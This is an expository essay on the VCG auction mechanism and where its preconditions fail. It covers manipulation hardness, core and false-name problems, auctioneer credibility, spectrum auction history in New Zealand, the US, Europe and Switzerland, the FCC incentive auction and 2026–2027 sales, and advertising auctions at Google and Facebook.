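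In *Hard-to-Manipulate VCG-Based Auctions*, Sanghvi and Parkes (2004) accept that profitable lies exist and try to make them hard to find. They show that if a fast allocation method meets two mild conditions, finding a profitable lie is NP-hard, even for someone who knows all the other bids. They also show how to modify any allocation method to meet the conditions without losing efficiency. But NP-hardness describes only the worst case, and they acknowledge that their guarantee is much weaker than strategy-proofness. The highest-bid-first method in the example already meets both conditions, yet Ben's lie was easy to find.

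### A hardness assumption that failed in 2026

Hardness results are theorems with preconditions too, and one of the most widely used preconditions turned out to be false in October 2026. The Exponential Time Hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a logical formula made of three-part clauses. According to the hypothesis, every method needs at least 2ᶜⁿ steps in the worst case, where n is the number of variables and c is a positive constant. An OpenAI model found a method whose exponent grows more slowly than n, and OpenAI published it with a proof in Lean. Anthropic published its own refutation, found by one of its Claude models, in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026).

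Researchers had derived many lower bounds from the hypothesis, including one on the time needed to find the largest group of mutually connected points in a network. Those derivations are still valid but no longer support their conclusions. In *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow points out that the conclusions may still be true. He adds that the new method doesn't help with some other NP-hard problems, such as finding a travelling salesman's shortest route.

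The allocation problem is still NP-hard, because its NP-hardness never depended on the refuted hypothesis. A method can beat 2ᶜⁿ and still take far longer than polynomial time. Nisan and Ronen's main theorem needs no assumption about computing. Their corollary, that every fast and truthful auction of this type must sometimes deny an item to the only bidder who wants it, assumes that P ≠ NP. This means that some problems with easily checked solutions have no polynomial-time method, which remains unproven. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, describes proofs by Anthropic and OpenAI of a related algebraic statement, VP ≠ VNP, which complexity theorists had long considered a warm-up for P ≠ NP.

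The new method won't make auctions easier to run either. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* (2026) that it tries every possibility unless the input has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. Fortnow predicts in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that no version of it will ever beat the search technique that practical solvers already use.

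Some real auctions can be solved even though the general problem is NP-hard. Ausubel and Milgrom mention package auctions for school milk in Chile and bus routes in London, which were small enough to run, yet sellers in such cases chose other payment rules over VCG. Ausubel and Milgrom conclude that complexity can't fully explain that choice.

### When licences are worth more together

Their main explanation is about money. Suppose a government sells two spectrum licences. Bidder 1 wants only the pair and would pay $2 billion for it. Bidders 2 and 3 want one licence each and would each pay $2 billion. All three bid honestly, and the auctioneer gives bidders 2 and 3 one licence each, for a total value of $4 billion.

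Without bidder 2, the other bidders could have received at most $2 billion in value, whether the pair went to bidder 1 or one licence went to bidder 3. With bidder 2 present, bidder 3 still receives a licence she values at $2 billion. Bidder 2's presence doesn't reduce the others' total value, so she pays nothing, and neither does bidder 3. The government therefore earns nothing, even though each of the three companies was willing to pay $2 billion. It could have expected about $2 billion if it had sold the licences as an indivisible pair in an ascending auction.

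This outcome lies outside the core, the set of outcomes that no group of participants, including the seller, could improve on by dealing among themselves. The government and bidder 1 would both be better off if they agreed on a price of $1 billion for the pair.

VCG leaves each bidder with a profit equal to what her presence adds to the total value. Bidders 2 and 3 each raise the total from $2 billion to $4 billion, so their profits add up to the full $4 billion. But each adds value only because the other is there to take the second licence. If bidder 3 were absent, the total would be $2 billion with or without bidder 2.

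The seller's revenue can also fall when another bidder joins or when the winners value the licences more. If bidder 3 stays away, the price rises from zero to $2 billion. If bidders 2 and 3 each value a licence at b billion dollars, with b between 1 and 2, each pays 2 − b billion dollars and the government earns 4 − 2b billion. Its revenue therefore falls from $2 billion when b is 1 to nothing when b is 2.

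Dishonest bidders can bring about the same result on purpose. Suppose bidders 2 and 3 value a licence at only $0.5 billion each. If they bid honestly, bidder 1 wins the pair and pays $1 billion. If they both bid $2 billion, they each win a licence and pay nothing. If only bidder 2 exaggerated, she would win a licence but pay $1.5 billion for it, three times its value to her. The dominant-strategy theorem shows that no bidder can gain by lying on her own, but it doesn't rule out two losing bidders gaining by agreeing to lie together.

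A single company can get the same result by bidding under two names. Say it values one licence at $0.5 billion and the pair at $1 billion. Under its own name it would have to pay $2 billion to take the pair from bidder 1. If it registers as two companies that each bid $2 billion for one licence, it wins both and pays nothing. Sanghvi and Parkes cite a proof by Makoto Yokoo, Yuko Sakurai and Shigeo Matsubara that no package auction can always choose the efficient allocation and also ensure that bidders never gain from using false names.

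The payment rule may lead even honest companies to change their plans. Suppose bidders 2 and 3, who again value a licence at $2 billion each, could merge before the auction and create another $1 billion in value by combining their operations. They would pay nothing as separate bidders, but the merged company would have to pay $2 billion to outbid bidder 1. They would therefore stay separate, and the extra value would never be created.

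All of these problems arise because bidder 1 wants only the pair. If she were instead willing to pay $1 billion for either licence and $2 billion for both, the licences would be substitutes for her. Without bidder 2, the licences would then be worth $3 billion to the other bidders, so bidder 2 would pay $1 billion, as would bidder 3. The government would earn $2 billion, and neither the losers' agreement nor bidding under a second name would be profitable.

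Ausubel and Milgrom prove that this holds generally. When a new bidder takes some of the goods, the other bidders are affected as if the price of those goods had risen. If the goods are substitutes, the others then want the remaining goods more, so each additional bidder adds less to the total value than she would have in a smaller auction. The outcome is therefore always in the core, extra bidders never reduce revenue, and neither false names nor agreements among losers are profitable. Agreements that include the winner can still be profitable, even when there is only one item.

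The converse makes VCG risky. Suppose the seller can't rule out bidders who add up the values of separate items. If even one bidder's values violate the substitutes condition, there are values for the others that produce every one of these faults. For some of the faults, the proof needs at least four possible bidders. The theorem shows that bad combinations exist, not how often they occur. Ausubel and Milgrom think the difficulty of ruling them out is enough to explain why many sellers are reluctant to use VCG.

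A seller could try to confine VCG to goods that every bidder regards as substitutes, but she would then have much less need for package bids. Milgrom had shown that when all goods are substitutes, separate prices for the individual items can always match supply to demand. Package bids are most valuable for complements, goods worth more together than the sum of their separate values, because a company like bidder 1 could otherwise pay for one licence and fail to get the other. Requiring substitutes makes VCG safe but excludes complements, which are the main reason for holding such an auction. Later designs raise the payments until the outcome is in the core, but truthful bidding is then no longer a dominant strategy.

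### An auctioneer who can cheat unseen

The VCG proof also assumes that the auctioneer charges what the formula requires. In *Credible Auctions*, Akbarpour and Li (2020) call an auction credible if the auctioneer can't gain from any departure from the rules that no single bidder could detect. Suppose someone bids $100 in a second-price auction, wins, and receives a bill for $99. The winner can't tell whether a rival bid $99 or the next bid was $60 and the auctioneer overcharged him.

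Akbarpour and Li considered auctions of a single item that maximise the seller's expected revenue and in which only the winner pays. They proved that no such auction can be credible and strategy-proof and also static, meaning that each bidder submits one sealed bid. The three most familiar formats each achieve two of these properties:

| Format | Static | Strategy-proof | Credible |
|---|---|---|---|
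| First-price: the winner pays her own bid | Yes | No | Yes |
| Second-price | Yes | Yes | No |
| Ascending: the price rises until one bidder is left | No | Yes | Yes |

For honesty to be a dominant strategy, the winner's price has to depend on the other bids. In a sealed-bid auction, the auctioneer sees all the bids before she announces the price, so she can raise it towards the winner's bid without risking the sale. She can't do this in a first-price auction, because the winner already knows that the price is her own bid.

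In an ascending auction the auctioneer never learns the most the winner would pay, so inventing bids risks losing the sale. Suppose each bidder's value is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100, and she sets a minimum price of $50, which maximises her expected revenue. The price has reached $60 when the second-to-last bidder drops out. She is certain to get $60 if she stops there. If she pretends that the rival is still bidding until the price reaches $70, there is a one-in-four chance that the last bidder quits and the item goes unsold, so she earns $52.50 on average, which is less than she would have earned honestly.

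The auctioneer would gain by pretending that a rival is still bidding if she had set the minimum price too low. With no minimum and a price of $20, pretending that the rival goes on to $50 would yield $31.25 on average instead of $20. The ascending auction's credibility therefore depends on a well-chosen minimum price, and the auctioneer needs to know the distribution of values to choose it.

There is some evidence of this kind of cheating. Akbarpour and Li quote a Connecticut auctioneer who ran second-price sales and admitted that he had charged a trusting elderly customer his full bid on every lot, even when the next bid was much lower. They also quote a trade newsletter's report that some online advertising sellers raised their minimum prices after seeing the bids. Neither account measures how common the practice is.

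Their proof assumes that each bidder communicates with the auctioneer privately, that the bidders' values are independent and come from the same distribution, and that the auctioneer has no private information. If all the bidders announced their bids publicly at the same moment, the auctioneer couldn't misreport them and the conflict would disappear. *Dynamic Threats to Credible Auctions* (Banchio, Skrzypacz and Yang, 2025) shows that if the auctioneer has private information about what the item costs her, even the revenue-maximising first-price auction is no longer credible, while an ascending auction still can be.

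The VCG preconditions include an honest auctioneer and an isolated sale. Publishing the bids would help keep the auctioneer honest but make it harder to isolate the sale, because outsiders such as the banks and unions in Rothkopf's construction example could see the bids too. Encryption might resolve this conflict by letting bidders verify the result without seeing one another's bids. Ausubel and Milgrom considered this technically feasible.

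### Deciding whether a conflict is structural

To judge how serious a conflict is, one can ask what would have to change for it to disappear.

If the conflict follows from a theorem, the question is whether the system meets that theorem's preconditions. An exchange whose buyers and sellers have private, independent values in overlapping ranges is subject to Myerson and Satterthwaite's result, however it is designed. It has to find a subsidy or give up one of the other aims. The credibility trilemma is easier to avoid, because private communication is partly a choice. It still applies to a seller who must keep bids secret, has no trusted way to verify them, and must finish too quickly for an ascending auction. Akbarpour and Li note that some advertising auctions have only milliseconds to run.

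Other conflicts follow from the purpose of the system, so removing them would also remove the reason for wanting the guarantee. VCG works well for substitutes, but restricting the sale to substitutes would defeat the purpose of a government that wants package bids because its licences are complements. A guarantee that combines truthful bidding, competitive revenue and safety from false names is therefore structurally unreachable for the sales that government has in mind, even though an auction of other goods could meet it.

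A conflict between preconditions is not structural if it arises only because meeting them together currently takes too much effort or computation, however much that is. A bidder can't value a million packages by hand, but a company whose values follow a simple formula can do it by computer. Exact optimisation is feasible for small sales, and better solvers make it feasible for larger ones. Nisan and Ronen's theorem applies to sales that are still too large, where the auctioneer has to approximate and can't expect the VCG formula to keep bidders honest.

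Conflicts between preconditions need more caution when they depend on an unproved assumption than when they rest on a theorem or an estimate of the computation required. Before October 2026, someone could have cited the Exponential Time Hypothesis as a permanent reason why certain calculations were out of reach. Its refutation removed that reason without making the calculations any faster in practice. An engineer who rejects a guarantee because it requires too much computation should therefore record the problem size, the method she tried and the date, so that someone else can repeat the estimate later.

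## Comparing the theorem with the record: spectrum auctions since 1990

Since about 1990, governments have sold companies the right to transmit on particular radio frequencies, and they have repeatedly chosen payment rules other than the VCG mechanism's. VCG ought to have suited these sales, because economists who knew the theorem well designed many of them, the licences were valuable enough to justify an elaborate procedure, and many bidders wanted packages of licences. Each choice of payment rule shows which guarantee the designers gave up and which they tried to keep.

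### Six dollars for a licence in New Zealand

New Zealand began its spectrum sales with Vickrey's second-price rule. *About spectrum auctions*, an official history by Radio Spectrum Management, says that a 1989 law created property rights in spectrum and that the government first sold them by tender. The government set no minimum price. *Selling Spectrum Rights* (McMillan 1994) reports that one company bid NZ$100,000 and paid NZ$6, and another bid NZ$7 million and paid NZ$5,000.

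Neither price contradicts Vickrey's theorem, which is about honest bidding, not revenue. The government could have guarded against low prices by setting a minimum, and the theorem would still have held, because a minimum price works like one more rival bid, fixed in advance. With a minimum of NZ$50,000, the first company would have paid NZ$50,000 and would still have had no reason to misstate its value.

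The theorem assumes an isolated sale, and that assumption failed when the New Zealand government offered seven nearly identical national television licences. A company that wanted one licence had to guess which of the seven would attract the least competition. The state betting agency bid NZ$401,000 for each of six licences and won one, for NZ$100,000. A broadcasting company bid less, about NZ$255,000 for a single licence, but paid NZ$200,000, twice as much as the agency.

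The extreme cases are probably not typical. Crandall (1998), in *New Zealand Spectrum Policy*, compared New Zealand's second-price cellular sales with later American sales of mobile licences and found very similar prices after adjusting for demographic differences. The sales of those licences may have embarrassed the government more than they reduced its revenue. It still dropped the second-price rule, and in 1996 it held its first sale with open bidding.

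### Open bidding in the United States

In 1993 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American spectrum, had to sell thousands of mobile licences that differed in area and bandwidth. *Discovering Auctions* (Teytelboym, Li and colleagues, 2021), a survey of the work that won Paul Milgrom and Robert Wilson a Nobel prize, explains why the obvious formats looked bad. Some companies wanted one local licence and others wanted a national network. Selling the licences one after another would make a company value each before knowing which others it could get. If the FCC took sealed bids for packages instead, small companies would know too little to bid well against national ones.

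Milgrom, Wilson and their colleagues proposed the simultaneous multiple-round auction, in which all the licences are on sale at once. In each round, bidders submit bids on individual licences, and the FCC then publishes the highest bid on each. A new bid must exceed the highest bid on that licence by a set increment. Bidding stays open on every licence until a round brings no new bids on any of them.

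A deadline encourages bidders to hold back until the last minute, but without one an auction could last indefinitely if everyone waited to see what the others did. To discourage waiting, the designers added an activity rule, which limits how much a company can bid for later to roughly what it bid for earlier. The rule is still in use, and in July 2026 the FCC proposed that bidders in its next sale be active on 95% of their eligibility, which it measures in points. A company with 100 points that bid on licences worth only 76 points would keep 80, since 76 is 95% of 80, and permanently lose the other 20.

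The first auction of this kind sold paging licences for $617 million in July 1994, and a broader sale that ran from the end of 1994 into 1995 raised over $7 billion. Other countries soon copied the format.

Milgrom later proved that the simultaneous ascending auction ends close to a competitive equilibrium if all bidders regard the licences as substitutes and each bids in every round for the licences she would most like at current prices. Every bidder then holds the licences she would choose at the final prices, apart from small errors due to the bid increment. If even one bidder regards some licences as complements, prices that achieve this may not exist.

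This guarantee is weaker than VCG's because it assumes straightforward bidding, whereas VCG makes honest bidding each bidder's best choice. Suppose Ann values each of two identical licences at 10, and Ben wants only one, which he values at 8. If Ann bids for both until Ben gives up, the price reaches 8 and she pays 16 for licences worth 20, a profit of 4. If she asks for only one from the start, the auction ends at once at a price near zero and her profit is about 10. In a VCG auction she would win both and pay 8, the value Ben loses, for a profit of 12, so she would have no reason to hold back. As Teytelboym and colleagues note, a bidder who wants several licences almost always has some reason to understate her demand when doing so lowers the price of all of them.

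A company that needs a package also risks winning only part of it. Suppose it values licence A at 3, licence B at 3 and the pair at 10. It bids 5 for A, more than A alone is worth, while leading on B. If a rival then pushes B above 7, the company does best to let B go and take a loss of 2 on A. If B stops at 6, the company buys the pair for 11 and loses 1. Economists call this the exposure problem. Some companies respond by bidding too cautiously for packages they ought to win.

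Publishing every bid helped companies judge what licences were worth, but it also let them send each other messages. In a 1996 auction, US West and McLeod were competing for a licence in Rochester, Minnesota, which was market number 378. US West then bid $313,378 and $62,378 for two Iowa licences on which McLeod had been leading. The last three digits showed McLeod that US West was retaliating over Rochester. The VCG theorem assumes that bidders act independently, and publishing the bids made that harder to ensure. The FCC has since restricted the amounts that bidders may enter, and it now withholds their names until bidding closes.

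The early auctions went better than these problems might suggest. Teytelboym and colleagues cite studies which found that similar licences sold for similar prices and that companies assembled the groups of licences they wanted.

The FCC later moved to a clock format for large sales. It announces a price for a type of licence, bidders state how many they want at that price, and the price rises as long as demand exceeds supply. The FCC said it changed formats because a clock needs fewer rounds. If bidders want five licences and only four nearly identical ones are available, the older format needs four rounds to raise all four prices by one increment, while a clock needs one.

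### Package bids and core payments

European regulators addressed the exposure problem more directly by letting companies bid for packages. Britain introduced the combinatorial clock auction in 2008, and countries including Austria, Switzerland, Canada and Australia later used it. It starts with a clock stage like the one above. Each company may then submit sealed bids for as many packages as it likes, within limits that depend on its earlier bidding. A computer selects the combination of bids with the highest total, accepting at most one from each company, so a company wins either a whole package or nothing.

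In a final stage, companies bid for particular frequencies. Under the *2600 MHz (2010) Rules of Procedure* of RTR, the Austrian regulator, the principal stage determines how many blocks each company gets and the assignment stage determines which ones. RTR also gave applicants a simulation tool for checking how its rules determined winners and prices. A bidder can use such a tool to check the arithmetic, but she still has to trust the auctioneer to enter genuine bids.

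The payment rule starts from VCG and corrects its worst result. In the earlier example of two licences, bidders 2 and 3 won one each and paid nothing, although bidder 1 had offered $2 billion for the pair. A core-selecting rule requires the two winners to pay at least $2 billion between them, so that bidder 1 and the government could not both gain by making a deal with each other instead. Many combinations of payments meet this requirement. Most regulators choose the lowest total, then split it so that the payments are as close as possible to the VCG payments. Both VCG payments are zero here, so each winner pays $1 billion.

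The correction costs VCG's main guarantee. The table shows what happens when bidders 2 and 3 bid less than their true $2 billion:

| Bids of bidders 2 and 3 | VCG payments | Core payments nearest to VCG |
|---|---|---|
| $2 billion and $2 billion | 0 and 0 | $1 billion and $1 billion |
| $1 billion and $2 billion | 0 and $1 billion | $0.5 billion and $1.5 billion |
| $0.9 billion and $0.9 billion | Bidder 1 wins and pays $1.8 billion | Bidder 1 wins and pays $1.8 billion |

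In the second row, bidder 2 halves her payment by halving her bid, and bidder 3 pays the difference. Under VCG she would have gained nothing by this. But bidder 3 can reason the same way, so each has to guess what the other will bid. If both lower their bids too far, they lose licences that were worth $4 billion to them.

The remaining guarantee also applies only to the bids, not to the values behind them. A core-selecting auction protects the seller from embarrassment over the bids she has received, but it can't protect her from bids that are too low. In the last row, the outcome is in the core based on the submitted bids, yet bidders 2 and 3 could have offered the government much more than $1.8 billion and still made a profit.

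### Raising a rival's price

VCG payments and core payments both depend on what other companies bid, so a company can sometimes raise a rival's payment without raising its own. Suppose there are two licences, and Xenia and Yves each value one at 10 and a second at 2. Each wins one and pays 2, the amount the other would have paid for it. If Xenia instead claims that a second licence is worth 9 to her, she still wins one and pays 2, but Yves pays 9.

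Xenia gains nothing from this if she cares only about her own licence and payment, as the VCG theorem assumes. A mobile company might well care, because a rival that has spent more on spectrum may have less for building its network, and because its managers will have to explain the bill to shareholders. The theorem's precondition that a bidder's payoff equals her value minus her payment then fails.

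The trick reduces the bidder's profit if she misjudges her rival. If Yves valued his first licence at only 8, Xenia's claim would win her both licences for 10. They are worth 12 to her, so she would make a profit of 2 instead of the 8 she would have made by bidding honestly. In a combinatorial clock auction, companies learn a good deal about one another's demand during the clock stage, and under some versions of the rules a company could be almost certain of its final package. It could then inflate its bids for larger packages at little risk.

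Switzerland's auction of February 2012 is the best-known suspicious case. It raised CHF 996,268,000, according to ComCom's *Orange, Sunrise and Swisscom purchase mobile radio frequencies at auction* (2012), the regulator's announcement. Telecompaper's *Switzerland raises almost CHF 1 bln in spectrum auction* breaks down the payments. Sunrise paid CHF 482 million for 160 MHz, and Swisscom, the market leader, paid CHF 360 million for blocks that add up to 255 MHz. Orange paid CHF 155 million. (Telecompaper puts Sunrise's share of the spectrum at almost 40% and Swisscom's at 42%, but if 255 MHz was 42%, Sunrise had about 26%.)

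Sunrise paid more than twice as much per megahertz, and the mix of frequencies does not explain the difference, since Swisscom won at least as much as Sunrise in every band. But the payments don't prove that anyone tried to hurt Sunrise. In the example above, Yves would also have paid 9 if a second licence had really been worth 9 to Xenia. Swisscom may have been willing to pay more for extra spectrum than its smaller rivals were, in which case the formula would charge Sunrise for keeping that spectrum from Swisscom. Swissinfo reported at the time that all three companies said they were satisfied.

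Austria's 2013 auction provides somewhat more direct evidence. It raised about €2 billion from three companies, far more than most observers had expected. The regulator attributed the high total to aggressive bidding and said that most of the roughly 4,000 sealed package bids were for very large packages. When such a bid loses, it raises the prices rivals pay. A company hoping to push a competitor out of the market would submit the same kind of bid, so it is hard to tell the two motives apart from the bids alone.

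Switzerland used a plain clock auction, in which companies pay the same price for identical blocks, for its next big sale in 2019. Telecompaper's *Switzerland awards 5G frequencies after eight days of bidding* reports payments of about CHF 196 million by Swisscom, CHF 95 million by Salt (formerly Orange) and CHF 89 million by Sunrise. Swisscom won the most spectrum and this time paid the most. A plain clock auction doesn't allow package bids, which brings back the exposure problem, but its prices are easy for a manager to explain to a board.

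### Buying back television channels

The hardest spectrum sale so far was the American incentive auction of 2016 and 2017. To move frequencies from television to mobile phones, the FCC bought broadcasting rights from stations in one auction and sold the cleared spectrum to mobile companies in another. Stations that didn't sell could keep broadcasting, but the FCC had to fit them into fewer channels without letting neighbouring stations interfere.

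VCG would have been a poor fit. The FCC would have had to find the cheapest set of stations to buy, among all sets that left room for the rest, and then solve the problem again without each winner in turn. A winner's payment is the difference between two of these totals. If the total is $10 billion and the computer gets within 1% of the best answer, a payment could be wrong by $100 million, which is more than the roughly $57 million that the average winning station received.

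The FCC used a descending clock instead. It offered each station a high price to give up its channel, then lowered the offers step by step. Before it lowered a station's offer, a program called a solver tried to find a channel for that station alongside every station that had already chosen to stay on the air. If the solver found one, the FCC lowered the offer, and the owner could accept the new price or leave the auction and keep broadcasting. If the solver proved that no channel was left, the FCC stopped lowering the offer and owed the station that price.

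The solver had only a short time for each check, and it occasionally timed out. The FCC treated a timeout like proof that the station didn't fit, so the offer stopped falling.

Honest behaviour was still a dominant strategy for the owner of a single station. If a station is worth $30 million to its owner, she should stay in the auction while the offer is above $30 million and leave when it falls below. If the solver runs out of time when the offer is $50 million, she sells at that price. She never reports a value that she could distort. Her offers never rise, and other owners' decisions and the solver determine when they stop falling. Milgrom and Ilya Segal, who worked on the design, proved that these two conditions make the auction strategy-proof, however good or bad the solver is. Economists call such auctions obviously strategy-proof because owners can easily see that honest behaviour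 is their best strategy.

This is the reverse of what Nisan and Ronen found for VCG, where failing to compute the best allocation gives bidders a reason to lie. In the incentive auction, a time-out could cost the FCC money by leading it to buy a station for which a channel existed. This made the auction less efficient but kept it truthful. A time-out also could not leave a station without a channel, because the FCC let a station go back on the air only after the solver had produced a complete list of channel assignments, which anyone could check for interference.

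The theorem still held only if each owner had one station. An owner with two in the same city could keep one out of the auction, so that the channels filled up sooner and the offer for the other stopped at a higher price. If each station is worth $30 million to the owner and both would have sold for $40 million, selling both gains her $20 million. If holding one back raises the price of the other to $80 million, she gains $50 million. This was a practical concern because several investment firms had bought up stations before the auction.

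The FCC first tried to clear 126 MHz, and reduced the target until mobile companies would pay what the stations were asking:

| Clearing target | Cost of the stations | Mobile companies' bids |
|---|---|---|
| 126 MHz | $86.4 billion | $23.1 billion |
| 114 MHz | $54.6 billion | $21.5 billion |
| 108 MHz | $40.3 billion | $19.7 billion |
| 84 MHz | $10.05 billion | $19.8 billion |

The auction paid 175 stations a total of $10.05 billion. Mobile companies received 70 of the 84 MHz, and more than $7 billion went towards reducing the federal deficit. The FCC learned from the auction that the market would support no more than two thirds of its first target, which it could not have known in advance.

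### The 2026 sale and the one to follow

The FCC held no spectrum auctions between 2022 and 2026, partly because its legal authority to do so had lapsed. It resumed with Auction 113, which ran from 2 to 23 June 2026. Seventeen companies qualified and bid over 72 rounds (FCC, 2026). Seven of them won all 200 licences for $3,572,889,200 (FCC, *Auction of Advanced Wireless Services (AWS-3) Licenses Closes*, 2026).

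These licences were left over from an auction that began in 2014, most of them because two companies backed by Dish Network had defaulted. The two had bid alongside Dish itself and claimed $3.3 billion in discounts meant for small businesses. The FCC decided that Dish controlled them and refused the discounts. The companies then defaulted on 197 licences, and the spectrum lay unused for over a decade. One bidder with several identities is a problem for VCG, and here it was also a problem for the format that replaced VCG.

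Auction 113 had no VCG-like stage. The FCC's *Auction 113 Technical Guide* (2025) describes a "clock-1" format, in which each item is a single licence on a specific frequency. The clock rounds settle who gets which licence, so no assignment stage is needed, as the FCC explained when it first described the format for the earlier Auction 108. The winner pays the final clock price. For a company that wants just one licence, this is close to Vickrey's rule, since the price stops at about the point where the last rival drops out. A company that wants several licences still faces the exposure problem. For Auction 108, which offered about 8,300 licences, the FCC considered sealed package bids (*Auction 108 Technical Guide For a Single-Round Auction Format*) but chose clock-1.

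The next sale will be much bigger. Congress has told the FCC to auction part of the Upper C-band by July 2027, and bidding will begin on 27 April 2027 (Neenan, 2026, *FCC Sets Upper C-band Auction Schedule*). Under the FCC's proposed rules of July 2026, it would sell eight identical 20 MHz blocks in each of 406 areas. A clock would set one price for all the blocks in an area.

During the clock stage, the FCC refuses any reduction that would leave fewer requests than blocks. A company that no longer wants blocks in one area because it is losing a neighbouring area may therefore have to keep them. It never pays more than the price at which it tried to drop them, but without the neighbouring area they might be worth less to it than that.

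VCG-like pricing is used afterwards, to decide which specific blocks each winner gets. A company that has won three blocks in an area, for example, may prefer some positions to others, so it states in a sealed bid how much extra it would pay for each possible position. The computer chooses the arrangement with the highest total bids that keeps each company's blocks next to one another. Winners pay just enough that no group of companies would have paid more for a different arrangement. Among the payments that meet this condition, the FCC proposed to choose the set nearest to VCG's.

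With two winners, this is almost exactly Vickrey's original auction. Suppose one company has five blocks, the other has three, and both want the lower frequencies. If the first would pay $4 million for them and the second $9 million, the second gets them and pays $4 million. The core requirement can add to payments only when there are three or more winners, so with two, honest bidding is a dominant strategy for each, at least within that area. When it does add to payments, a bidder may again gain by shading its bid, as in the table of core payments.

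Most of the preconditions on the VCG list can be met here because the problem is so small. If three companies have won four, three and one blocks, the company with three blocks has four positions to value, and there are only six possible arrangements, all of which the computer can check. Companies have already committed to the main price, so budgets are unlikely to matter much and the FCC has less to lose from low revenue. The FCC's *Auction 107 Assignment Phase Technical Guide* (2020) set out a similar stage for its auction of the neighbouring frequencies in 2020 and 2021. In that auction, the clock phase raised about $80.9 billion and the assignment bids about $250 million, or 0.3% of the total.

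The assumption of an isolated sale remains doubtful even at this scale, because companies prefer to have the same frequencies in neighbouring areas. The FCC addresses this by assigning the 20 most populous areas first, one at a time, so that a company knows which frequencies it holds in the big cities when it bids for the areas around them. This makes later bids easier, but a company bidding in New York still has to consider how the result will affect its bids elsewhere, and the dominant-strategy theorem assumes there is no such effect.

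### Success by other measures

An auction designer might object to calling any of this a failure. Teytelboym and colleagues call auction design "one of the great success stories in economics", and they describe a long exchange in which practical problems led to new theorems, which in turn led to better rules. The activity rule came from thinking about why bidders wait. The difficulties with complements in the 1994 format led to years of research on substitutes. Milgrom and Segal's theorem explains why the incentive auction could tolerate an imperfect solver.

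This seems right about auction theory as a whole. The designers relied on theorems throughout, and they generally chose ones whose preconditions they could come closer to meeting. But this gives no reason to expect that VCG's theorem in particular would protect a government selling complementary licences, and few of the designers expected it to.

The evidence that these auctions succeeded also needs careful reading. Revenue depends heavily on what is for sale and how much money the industry has, so we can learn little about auction formats from the fact that one band raised $81 billion and another $3.6 billion. The FCC announced that Auction 113 had exceeded expectations, but it was judging its own sale. The theorems are mainly about efficiency, which nobody can measure directly because companies don't reveal what licences are worth to them. Similar prices for similar licences are a good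 sign, but they would also appear if every large company had quietly reduced its demand.

No government has sold the same licences both ways. The closest comparison, Crandall's study, found little difference in price between New Zealand's second-price sales and the American auctions, but it covered cellular licences rather than packages. The case that VCG would have done worse in the big package sales therefore rests mainly on theory, supported by the repeated decisions of people with a lot of money at stake. Some of those decisions were probably imitation. After 1994 regulators could point to an American design that had already raised billions, and ministers who remembered New Zealand's NZ$6 licence had little reason to try a second-price auction.

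## Checking how bidders behave where truthful rules are in use

Advertising is the best example of VCG in use. Facebook sells ads by VCG, and in late 2012 Google adopted something close to it for ads matched to the text of a web page. *The VCG Auction in Theory and Practice* (Varian and Harris, 2014), a short account by two Google employees, describes both cases. Unlike spectrum sales, markets like these and laboratory experiments can show whether bidders report their true values when that is their best choice.

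### Two ways to price a click

Suppose a page has two slots for ads. The top slot gets 100 clicks a day and the lower one 60. Three advertisers want a slot, and a click is worth $10 to the first, $6 to the second and $2 to the third. If all three bid honestly, they pay these amounts per day:

| Value of a click | Slot won | VCG | Generalized second-price |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | Top | $360 | $600 |
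| $6 | Lower | $120 | $120 |
| $2 | None | $0 | $0 |

In the generalized second-price auction (GSP), which Google introduced for search ads in February 2002, each winner pays per click the bid of the advertiser one place below. In VCG, the first advertiser pays the loss she causes the others. Without her, the second advertiser would move up and gain 40 clicks worth $6 each, and the third would gain 60 clicks worth $2 each, so she pays $360.

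Honesty is not a dominant strategy in GSP, although the rule looks like Vickrey's. The first advertiser earns $400 by bidding honestly. If she bids $5 instead, she gets the lower slot at $2 a click and earns $480. Under VCG, the same $5 bid would cut her profit from $640 to $480. Some advertisers probably didn't know that honesty could lose them money under GSP. *Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms* (Li, 2017) cites earlier research on Google's advertising materials, which appeared to imply that GSP was strategy-proof.

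Advertisers who bid every day adjust to the rule they face. Varian and Harris therefore look for stable prices, at which no advertiser would prefer another slot at that slot's price. If the third advertiser keeps bidding $2, the price of the top slot can settle anywhere from $3.60 to $5.20 a click. At $3.60, Google collects $480 in total, the same as under VCG. The lowest stable revenue under GSP always equals the revenue under VCG.

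A few months after GSP launched, Eric Veach, the engineer who had designed most of it, devised a truthful alternative, which Varian recognised as VCG. They seriously considered switching that summer but shelved the idea because GSP was growing fast and needed the engineers' attention, VCG was harder to explain, and advertisers would have had to raise their bids. In the example, an advertiser who had learned to bid $3.60 under GSP should bid her full $6 under VCG. If Google had switched and she had left her bid at $3.60, its revenue would have fallen from $480 to $384.

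By 2012 Google wanted to do things that GSP could not easily price, such as enlarging one very relevant ad and dropping three mediocre ones. The best GSP bid also depends on how many clicks each position gets, which changes with the page layout, while the value of a click mostly stays the same. Varian and Harris describe Google's resulting system as reasonably close to a pure Vickrey auction and think it works well, though they give no figures.

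### Where advertising fits the theorem

Several of VCG's preconditions are much easier to meet here than in a spectrum sale. Each advertiser can win only one slot, so slots are substitutes and the worst revenue problems disappear. Each bid is a single number rather than a list of package values, and the computer finds the best allocation by sorting the bids. Google doesn't need to predict clicks to set the payments, because it can charge and refund advertisers for each click as it happens. For example, it can charge the first advertiser $6 for each click on her own ad and refund her $4, the difference between the two bids below hers, for each click on the ad underneath. If her ad gets 100 clicks and the one underneath gets 60, she pays $600 − $240 = $360.

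Limiting each advertiser to a single number also removes some bad outcomes. Suppose advertisers could instead name a separate value for each slot. The first could bid only on the top slot and the second only on the lower one, while the third doesn't bid because she has no hope of winning. Nobody pays anything, because nobody displaces anyone, and no advertiser can gain by changing her bid alone. Dütting, Fischer and Parkes (2011), in *Simplicity-Expressiveness Tradeoffs in Mechanism Design*, explain that taking one bid and multiplying it by each slot's click rate eliminates these zero-revenue equilibria in both VCG and GSP. But they also prove that any simplified VCG auction that keeps the efficient VCG outcome as an equilibrium has another equilibrium with far lower revenue. Their analysis assumes that advertisers know one another's values, which is more plausible for rivals who bid against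 each other thousands of times a day than for bidders in a single sale.

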